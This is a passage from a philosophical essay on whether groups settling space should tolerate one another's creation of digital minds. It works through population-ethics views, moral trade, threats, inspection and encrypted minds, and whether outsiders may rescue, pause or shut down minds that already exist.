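An empty galaxy scores zero on all four views. To a total utilitarian, the majority's galaxy lacks 99.85 per cent of the possible value. Someone who uses a critical level of 6, or who multiplies suffering by a million, considers the majority's people better than an empty galaxy but the utilitarians' minds worse than one. On the asymmetric view, both populations are worse than an empty galaxy, and the utilitarians' is 10,000 times as bad as the majority's.

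Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the verdict. With a critical level of 3, the utilitarians' galaxy scores about +10¹⁵. Their galaxy is also better than an empty one if suffering is weighted 50,000 times instead of a million, because the ranking reverses at a weight of about 80,000. Two people can therefore hold the same kind of view and still condemn each other's galaxies.

The length of each life can also matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone might run a digital being to do one task and then shut it down. Even if the being was happy throughout, it might accumulate too little welfare to reach the critical level, so on a critical-level view a future full of such beings could be worse than nothing.

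Only the billion minds at −50 have a complaint of their own. A critical-level theorist would condemn the utilitarians' galaxy even if nobody in it suffered. She may be right that the minds at +4 make the world worse, but they would have no reason to wish she had prevented them, so she would not be objecting on their behalf.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The asymmetric view develops two common beliefs, even if it may seem arbitrary to count misery and ignore happiness. These beliefs are that we must not create miserable people and that we need not create happy ones. Jeff McMahan named this pair "the Asymmetry" in 1981, and the same beliefs lend support to Benatar.

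Jan Narveson had defended it in "Utilitarianism and New Generations" (1967) by asking who would be affected. If a couple decide not to have a happy child, no child exists to miss the happiness, but if they have a miserable child, that child suffers. Narveson later summed up his position by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people.

In "Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry" (2020), Johann Frick compares creating someone to making a promise. We ought to keep the promises we make, and we have a reason not to make one we know we will break, but we have no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. Frick thinks our reasons to make a person's life go well work the same way and apply only if that person exists. Someone who creates a miserable being therefore takes on a demand they can't meet, while someone who creates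 nobody leaves no demand unmet.

The comparison explains the two beliefs well, but it doesn't address risk. Any couple who have a child take a small risk that its life will be terrible. If the child's expected happiness counts for nothing, it can't justify even a tiny chance of misery, and nobody should have children. To avoid this conclusion, McMahan later considered whether the good things in a life might cancel out the bad without giving anyone a reason to create that life.

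This helps with a single life that contains both happiness and misery. It is much less clear whether happiness in one life can cancel misery in another. If it can, both galaxies are roughly neutral on the asymmetric view, and neither group has to stop. But a mind at −50 might reasonably object that someone else's happiness has nothing to do with its own suffering.

### One bad star system

Total utilitarians have a different problem with risk. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, people can choose between a guaranteed utopia in our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of an almost ideal use of the whole reachable cosmos, and extinction otherwise. On the total view, the gamble is far more valuable because the cosmos is so much bigger. Many people find this fanatical, and some respond by capping how much value the future can have.

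A simple formula shows how a ceiling might work. Let *g* good star systems have a value of *g*/(*g* + 1), so that one is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and their total value never exceeds 1. Let *b* bad star systems have a value of −*b*/(*b* + 1), so that one is worth −0.5.

Goods and bads can be combined in different ways. Forethought compares a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. If we apply the formula to goods and bads separately and then add the results, the mixed future scores about 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41, and the future without bads scores 0.83. If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the formula, the mixed future has nine units left and scores 0.9, so it ranks higher.

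When goods and bads are counted separately, even a tiny proportion of bads can cancel much of the value of a very large civilization. In Forethought's example, people have settled all 10²² stars within reach, and one part in 10²² of what they do is bad, which amounts to one star system's worth of bads. By the formula, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5, which leaves just under half of the achievable value. Nine bad star systems would leave about a tenth. If one part in a million is bad, as in the utilitarians' galaxy, the share of bads is 10¹⁶ times larger than the one part in 10²² that removed half the value.

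Someone who reasons this way can hardly leave any allotment alone, since one cruel colony anywhere could spoil the future for her. But the exact figure depends on assuming that a single solar system can get halfway to the ceiling. If the ceiling is a billion times higher, one bad star system hardly matters, but the view then starts to resemble the total view and its fanatical gambles.

Subtracting first avoids the oversensitivity but has another odd result, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, adding a utopia around one more star would make the whole future count as mostly great. It is hard to believe that one star could make up for all that misery, and perhaps just as hard to believe that one star could ruin everything. Neither result is a good basis for deciding when to tolerate a neighbour.

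### Nobody complains about an empty galaxy

Many of these condemnations would lose their force if only beings who exist, now or in the future, can complain. A group that creates a miserable mind would still wrong that mind, but a group that leaves its galaxy empty would wrong nobody there. So the utilitarians could not demand that the environmentalists fill their galaxy with happy minds, but the environmentalists could still object on behalf of the billion miserable minds in the utilitarians' galaxy.

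Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that, from some environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems on a large scale might be a catastrophe no matter how people divided them. On such views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve forever. That seems unfair to total utilitarians, who would consider the preserve a catastrophe. By their count, the value lost by leaving one galaxy empty is about 80,000 times as great as the harm from all the misery in a galaxy they populated.

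He can add that most people already believe something can be a loss even if it harms no one. In Parfit's example, a community's choice to use up its resources was worse for nobody, and we still think it acted wrongly. If everyone alive happily agreed to have no more children, most of us would think something terrible was happening, and not only because the last few people would be lonely.

These are good reasons to think an empty galaxy could be a great loss, but they are much weaker reasons for using force. Anyone who leaves Carlsmith's paperclip-makers alone has already accepted that people may waste what belongs to them. To make the environmentalists fill their galaxy, the utilitarian would have to coerce existing people for the sake of people who will exist only if he succeeds. The same point protects him to some extent, because a ban on creating his happy minds would wrong none of those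 minds but would stop an existing person from doing what he most wants to do.

The rule gives cautious people a reason never to create anyone, because any new being might have a complaint and creating no one avoids that risk. It also doesn't help settle the dispute between the humans and the Super Happy People, because human children exist and get hurt.

### The created being's own standards

Outsiders might instead count a life as bad only if it is bad by the standards of the being who lives it. The critical-level theorist would then have no case against the minds at +4, which like their lives. The Babyeaters' children would have a very strong complaint, since they run from their parents when they are about to be eaten. The Super Happy People would have a weak case for remaking humanity, because a human child hates having a broken arm but seldom concludes that its life is bad. Outsiders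 could agree on all this without first agreeing on a theory of wellbeing.

However, the makers may have chosen the standards by which the beings judge their lives. Suppose the utilitarians rewrite the billion miserable minds so that they approve of their lives but hurt exactly as much as before. Under the proposal, the number of victims falls from a billion to none. Outsiders could refuse to count approval from beings designed to approve of anything, but they would then need their own view of which lives are bad, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

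Standards also change over a lifetime. A Babyeater who survives childhood grows up to think that eating children is right, and an eaten child would probably have come to agree. But it would be strange to let the opinion of an adult who never existed override what a screaming child wants. For pain, what the being wants at the time seems a better guide than what it would have thought later. Using that guide also lets outsiders protect animals and simple minds, which have no opinion about their lives as a whole but plainly struggle to get away from what hurts them.

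This works for agony, but it helps less with a dull or confined life that the being has no wish to escape. People with different values are most likely to argue about lives like these.

### Complaints that everyone recognises

The groups could agree to act only on complaints that all of them recognise. All four ways of counting treat a life at −50 as bad, so everyone would call it an improvement if the utilitarians could prevent those billion lives without changing anything else. The galaxy's score would rise from −4.6 × 10¹⁶ to about +4 × 10¹⁵ for someone who counts suffering a million times over, and to zero on the asymmetric view. Only the critical-level theorist would still prefer an empty galaxy, and no one living in the galaxy would share her objection.

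People who agree that something is bad may still disagree about what to give up to avoid it. Suppose the utilitarians can prevent the miserable lives only by creating nobody. They would accept one miserable mind for every million happy ones, while someone who thinks happiness adds nothing would not accept one even for every billion billion happy ones.

A rule that requires everyone's agreement also gives a veto to whoever is doing the harm. The Babyeaters, who write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy", would never recognise their children's complaint, so the rule would give the children no protection. Slave-owners could have blocked slaves' complaints in the same way. Excluding unreasonable groups from the agreement would solve this, but someone would have to decide which groups are unreasonable, and the excluded groups would say that the others were imposing their own values.

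A more practical version would stop groups from judging their own case. Outsiders could act on a complaint if the created being itself has that complaint and most of the other groups recognise it. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans and the Super Happy People both recognise what is wrong with eating a conscious child, so they could act against the Babyeaters. The Super Happy People would probably not persuade the Babyeaters that heartbreak is an injustice to human teenagers, so humans could go on as before.

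This gives the answer most human readers want, but partly by luck. If ten species like the Super Happy People had arrived, the humans would have lost too. Counting whoever happens to be present doesn't show which complaints are sound, but it does make it harder for one group to close another's galaxy because of a theory that nobody else holds.

### Banning the best lives

Outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and forbid something wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill include this among the ways a future could lose most of its value. A broadly liberal society might ban the most valuable things because they seemed unnatural or likely to undermine order, much as almost every country now bans most recreational drugs. People might also worry so much about moral error that they became meddlesome and paranoid, and restricted the freedom that moral progress needs.

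Such a ban would lose a great deal of value if the best lives are far better than all the others. Suppose there are a hundred possible kinds of mind. One produces 1,000 units of value from a given amount of resources, and the other ninety-nine produce 1 unit each. If a committee approves ninety kinds and rejects the ten strangest, and the best kind is among those ten, it loses 99.9 per cent of the value those resources could have produced.

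Moorhouse and MacAskill think value is probably spread this unevenly. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, although they doubt he would have. They also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has made. But human brains are much alike, so it would be surprising if people had already discovered the best experiences any mind could have.

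A person who is unsure which view is right might average the scores, but the result depends on the scale used for each view. Averaging the four results for the utilitarians' galaxy gives about −1.1 × 10¹⁶, which seems to favour a ban. But counting suffering a million times over is the same view as counting suffering once and happiness at a millionth of its usual weight, because both lead to the same choices. Written the second way, the view gives a score of −4.6 × 10¹⁰ and the average becomes about +5 × 10¹⁴, which reverses the verdict although nobody's moral view has changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss several ways to put different moral views on a common scale, and find that plausible methods can favour different options.

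There is still some reason to fear allowing agony more than forbidding bliss. People can later lift a ban, and the minds it prevented never existed to miss anything, but no one can undo a century of suffering. A total utilitarian will answer that the happiness lost in the meantime is also gone for good, even if nobody missed it.

The ban may also be harder to lift than it looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect humanity to capture essentially all the resources it will ever have during the first periods of space settlement, so the rules people make then could last a very long time. As a precaution, the ban could lapse after fifty years unless its supporters could identify the beings it protects and what those beings would have to complain about. On the asymmetric view, fifty years without happy minds would lose nothing of value. The total utilitarian would consider it an enormous loss, but would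 much prefer it to a permanent ban.

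## From refusing toleration to interfering

The neighbours of a group that creates miserable minds may agree that the practice is intolerable, and they may be right, but it doesn't follow that they should send an army to enforce a ban. On Forst's account, they no longer have good enough reasons to put up with the practice. They still need to know how destructive and expensive a war would be, whether they would win it and what would happen to the minds they meant to help. They could instead argue with the group, stop trading with it or pay it to give up the practice.

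### Criticism and refusal to deal

Criticism needs little more than a way to reach the other group, and it takes nothing away from anyone. Mill chose it when he said he would send missionaries to Utah. Criticism has worked well on some questions, partly because the victims took part. Forethought attributes much of the progress against discrimination and subjugation to people who protested, went on strike and built movements on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day can't do any of this, and neither can a mind designed never to complain. In such cases, criticism depends on outsiders who know how the beings live and on creators who care whether they themselves are wrong, whereas Yudkowsky's Babyeaters would have thought their critics wicked.

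Outsiders may also refuse to trade with the group, for example by declining to sell it computers or to buy what its minds produce. This is easy to justify even on a strict view of liberty, because nobody is entitled to another person's business. But it works only if the group needs something it can't get elsewhere, and a group with its own galaxy might barely notice. It can also hurt the wrong people first, since a group short of electricity can cut the supply to its minds long before its founders go without anything.

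### Paying a group to stop

In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither has changed their mind about animals or poverty, yet each thinks the world is better for the deal. Ord calls this moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. His definition also covers paying someone to give up meat.

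The utilitarians with a million billion minds in each galaxy might accept a deal like this. Suppose they could prevent the billion miserable lives by screening every new mind, but the screening used up 1 per cent of the galaxy's resources. By their own count, they would lose happy lives worth 4 × 10¹³ to avoid misery worth 5 × 10¹⁰. They wouldn't do it unless somebody made up the loss, but neighbours who care more about misery could offer them another hundredth of a galaxy.

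However, the utilitarians have almost 20 billion galaxies. If the same problem arises in every one of those galaxies, the compensation comes to about 200 million galaxies, but the majority owns only the Milky Way. The division suited both sides because the majority wanted so little, but it also left the majority with almost nothing to offer as compensation.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust, which he divides into two kinds. One kind, factual trust, is confidence that the other side is keeping its word. Friends can ask each other once a year. Strangers can check receipts, or each can put money in escrow and lose it if they cheat. Governments have struggled with this kind of trust. In 1817 Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 to give up the slave trade, but ships went on carrying captives to Cuba for decades.

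Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Victoria gets nothing for her money if Paul was about to give up meat anyway. According to Ord, contracts can't help much with this, and the problem is smallest over short periods and between people who know each other's character. Groups in different galaxies would have neither advantage.

Some people will object to paying at all. When Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most British colonies, it gave £20 million to the slave-owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Paying the owners made abolition easier to pass, but it treated them as the injured party. The utilitarians have a better claim to compensation than the slave-owners did, because they don't want anyone to suffer and screening would require them to give up something they reasonably value.

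### Creating victims in order to be paid

If people will pay a group to stop a practice, someone else has a reason to start it. Ord considers a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless, and accepts that it could cancel much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas. But he doesn't expect it to make things worse overall, because people who believed their offers were doing harm would stop making them.

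This may be too hopeful for created beings. The owner of a large computer might create far more suffering beings than one person could harm by eating meat, and she could demand payment not to create them rather than wait for an offer. In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Suppose carrying out the threat would take one unit of her resources, and Bob would give up to a hundred to prevent it. If she expects him to pay, she could gain as much as a hundred from the threat. If she is sure he won't, she gains nothing by threatening and would lose one unit by carrying it out. Bob therefore does best if he never pays and she knows it. But if she doubts his resolve and carries out the threat, the animals suffer.

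Refusing is even harder when many people must do it, because each person who gives in saves the current victims, while others bear most of the harm from encouraging the next Alice.

Forethought distinguishes threats from trades by how the other party sees the result. If Alice threatens Bob, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been around, whether or not he gives in. But he would think the same about a neighbour who creates suffering minds out of religious conviction and has never asked him for anything. It seems better to ask whether the creator would make these beings if nobody else cared about them.

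Outsiders who can't tell whether someone is creating sufferers just to sell their release could offer to cover only the cost of stopping. Anyone doing that would gain nothing, and the utilitarians would break even on their screening. However, a creator who bargains hard will reject an offer that leaves her no better off.

Threats matter most to people who think suffering weighs much more than happiness. Forethought points out that, on such views, spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Even if no threat were ever carried out, scrupulous people might lose most of what they own to people willing to make threats. The obvious remedy is a law against threats, but it isn't clear that every side would accept and obey one.

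### A price nobody wants to pay alone

Outsiders may fail to raise the money even when nobody is threatening them. Suppose a hundred groups would each give up to $3 million to end a cruel practice, and its creators would stop for $100 million. If each group paid $1 million, they would all consider it worth the money. But each would rather keep its million and let the other ninety-nine pay slightly more.

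Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. It explains why people contribute too little to such goods with the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each of them values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to what everyone values. If they act separately, each gets 1,000 units of value. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets one unit from every galaxy, or a million in total. But a person who goes back to simulations while the others keep their word gets 1,000 units from his own galaxy and 999,999 from the rest, a gain of 999. Everyone has the same incentive to switch back, so unless something binds them, they all end up with 1,000.

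Governments usually deal with free-riding by taxing people. Forethought at first hoped that voluntary contracts would work as well once very capable AI had made them easy to write and hard to break, but came to think that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. Someone might even alter their own mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to pay for it. Social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. Forethought would therefore rather see power shared widely under a government that can tax people than split among millions of independent states that can't make one another contribute.

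This is a problem for live and let live, because no group can tax another's allotment. Some minds might go unrescued even if every group wants to rescue them. A common tax would solve that, but it would also take money from groups that see no victims, and voters might spend it badly, for example on punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. Forethought adds that a group able to pay together may also be easier to threaten.

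### Conditions written before the division

The majority has the best chance of protecting the minds utilitarians would create if it negotiates before anyone owns a galaxy. It can offer to give up its claim to billions of galaxies if whoever takes them agrees to screen new minds for lasting misery. The utilitarians might well agree, since they would lose only 1 per cent of what they hoped for. Forethought gives another reason to settle such things early. Many people could now get most of what they want from a modest share of resources, but once they are extremely rich they may always want more.

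The condition is also easier to justify at this stage because it doesn't take away anything anyone already owns. Someone who buys a field knowing that the public has a right of way across it can't complain about the walkers, but he can complain if the neighbours cut a path across it after he has bought it. If the majority demanded screening later, the utilitarians would have a similar complaint, because they would already hold a title, have made plans, and have given up the Milky Way in exchange.

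But this difference affects only the creators' complaint, since the parties can't sign away the minds' claims. If Carlsmith is right that owning a backyard never includes a right to abuse the people in it, then the creators never had a right to torture anyone, whatever the agreement left out, and neighbours who stop them take nothing that was theirs. Timing matters much more for milder demands, such as a rule that every mind must have friends. A group that creates solitary mathematicians could fairly say that it would have asked for different terms if it had known that the rule was coming.

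A strong coalition could abuse the opportunity to set conditions on who gets a galaxy. Suppose nine groups out of ten agree that nobody may have one unless the minds in it worship the nine groups' god. The tenth group doesn't own a galaxy yet, so refusing it a share seems to take nothing from it.

Something similar happened to the Mormons. In 1894 Congress agreed that Utah could become a state if its constitution prohibited plural marriage forever. Utah had no right to statehood, but Mormons had lived there for almost fifty years, and only Congress could make it a state. If Mill was right that these marriages were voluntary, outsiders who disapproved of them used their control over statehood to get a ban that he would not have let them impose by force.

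One reply to the coalition is that, before the division, its nine groups own the galaxies no more than the tenth does, so they can't demand concessions from it in exchange for a share. They can still fairly insist on a condition that answers a complaint the created beings themselves could make, because that limit applies to every group's share from the start. They should have to bargain for anything more. If they want the tenth group's minds to worship their god, they can offer that group a larger allotment and see whether it accepts.

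This rule would block the worship clause and allow the screening. It doesn't settle the disputes about blissful minds or contented servants, where the groups disagree about whether the beings have any complaint. A powerful coalition might also ignore the rule. The settlement would then be unjust, and the tenth group could reasonably feel less bound by its terms.

People who write conditions early also know less about the minds those conditions cover. Forethought expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make contracts ironclad, which would make a foolish clause permanent. The parties could instead forbid lasting misery without listing kinds of mind, and let a later panel judge each case. Owners would be less certain about what they own, but this seems better than a permanent list written by people who have never encountered a digital mind.

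### Looking inside

A condition does little good if nobody can check whether it is met, and checking is hard to reconcile with a liberal society once people can create minds on a computer at home. Neighbours can usually respect one another's privacy because a badly treated child may go to school, see a doctor or run into the street, and someone may notice. A mind on a private machine can do none of these things. Inspectors would miss it if they watched only the large data centres, but watching every computer would let them read everyone's letters and diaries.

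They would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose there are a billion home computers, and one in a million of them holds a suffering mind. An automatic test that is right 99 per cent of the time would find 990 of the thousand victims, but it would also flag about ten million harmless machines. Only about one in ten thousand of the flagged computers would contain a victim, so officials couldn't justify seizing a machine on the test result alone.

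Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which forgets everything except whether it found a crime, would reduce the intrusion. The groups could also build such an inspector together, so that none had to trust a rival's. But somebody has to decide what counts as a crime and act on the reports, and Kukathas would distrust anyone with that much power. A compromise is to inspect large installations routinely and enter homes only on specific evidence. This would leave some victims unprotected, as current rules on entering homes do.

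Some computations may be impossible to inspect. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process scrambled data without unscrambling it, so only someone with the key can read the result. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) argues that if digital minds can be conscious, encrypted ones probably can be too. In one example, a firm encrypts the brain emulations that work for it, then decodes their work. The emulations might have written papers about consciousness, so it would be odd if the encryption had removed all their experience. Moving the key to the next room, moving it a light-year away or destroying it doesn't seem to change this. Yet without the key, even someone who knew the machine's complete physical state couldn't feasibly work out what the mind was experiencing.

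Nobody has proved that this kind of encryption is secure, although jessicata reports that people generally believe it is possible. People who think only living tissue can be conscious will reject the argument. But if the argument is right, a group could hide a million victims from an inspector who had complete access to its machines.

The neighbours might try to draw conclusions from the secrecy itself. Suppose ten groups encrypt everything, and their practices are rated from 1 (harmless) to 10 (monstrous), with one group at each level. If the neighbours treat every secretive group as average, at 5.5, the five best groups gain by opening their machines. The average of those left is then 8, so groups 6 and 7 open theirs too, and this continues until only the worst group is still hiding.

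The reasoning works only if opening up is safe. A small sect that expects persecution has a good reason to hide even if it treats its minds well, and a firm may want to keep its methods secret. Secrecy might justify requiring a group to leave its keys with an arbiter that its rivals don't control, but it would be a poor reason to destroy the machines.

### When the beings already exist

Force would nearly always come too late to help a being in another galaxy. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so news of a crime there would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and help would take at least as long to get back. Only a safeguard the settlers had brought with them could act in time. The rest of this problem concerns groups that live much closer together.

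Force used before any minds are created affects only their makers. Neighbours who seize an empty computer take away the makers' property and freedom, perhaps unfairly, since the minds might have had good lives. Once the minds are running, switching off the same computer may kill them.

| What the neighbours do | What they need | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: move the beings to other machines and treat them | Hardware, upkeep and a way to relieve their suffering | The rescuers become their new owners |
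| Release: let the beings control their own running | Beings that can understand and use the choice | They have nowhere to go, or return to their makers |
| Pause: save the beings and stop the machines | Complete, reliable copies | Nobody ever restarts them |
| Shutdown: end the beings for good | Strong evidence that their lives are bad and can't improve | The beings wanted to live |

The first danger in the table has a historical precedent. From 1808 the Royal Navy seized slave ships off West Africa and landed many of the captives in Sierra Leone. Officials then apprenticed some of them to settlers or enlisted them as soldiers, often without asking what they wanted. Rescuers of digital minds might be tempted to do something similar, because the minds would be useful to them. Giving the group's machines to a trust for the beings would help, because nobody could then profit by invading.

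Release respects the beings most, but a simple mind in constant pain can't make use of it, so someone has to relieve the pain on its behalf. A pause is often the best first step because it ends the suffering and leaves the other options open. But a pause can also do harm. A mind that wakes after a century may find everyone it knew gone, and for one that never wakes, the pause is much the same as death.

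Permanent shutdown is hardest to justify when a being suffers and still wants to live. Suppose rescuers find the believer whose makers designed it to approve of its painful penances. It refuses treatment and begs them not to switch it off. Its approval doesn't excuse its makers, but its wish to live counts against killing it, because it now exists and would lose everything. It is hard to see how killing it would be acting on its behalf. When nobody is sure whether a being can feel, the rule that protects it in proportion to the probability that it can leaves open whether ending its life would protect it.

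The utilitarians' galaxy shows how much can change once the beings exist. Someone who gives suffering a million times the weight of happiness would have preferred an empty galaxy, and she would have wronged none of these minds by preventing them from existing. If she destroys the galaxy now, she ends the misery of a billion minds but kills about a million happy minds for each miserable one. The critical-level theorist would have no better excuse for destroying it. A total utilitarian would be doing the same kind of thing if he erased a thousand dull but contented minds to make room for a thousand brilliant ones.

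They could all accept that the happy minds should go on living and that someone should rescue the billion at −50. They could also use force to make the group screen new minds, if it refused every other arrangement and the war wouldn't cause more suffering than it prevented. This last condition is hard to meet, because the group controls the machines its minds run on and could threaten to delete the minds if anyone attacked. Even after an easy victory, whoever overthrew the group would have to pay for and maintain those machines, and would become responsible for almost a million billion contented minds that nobody had asked them to rescue.
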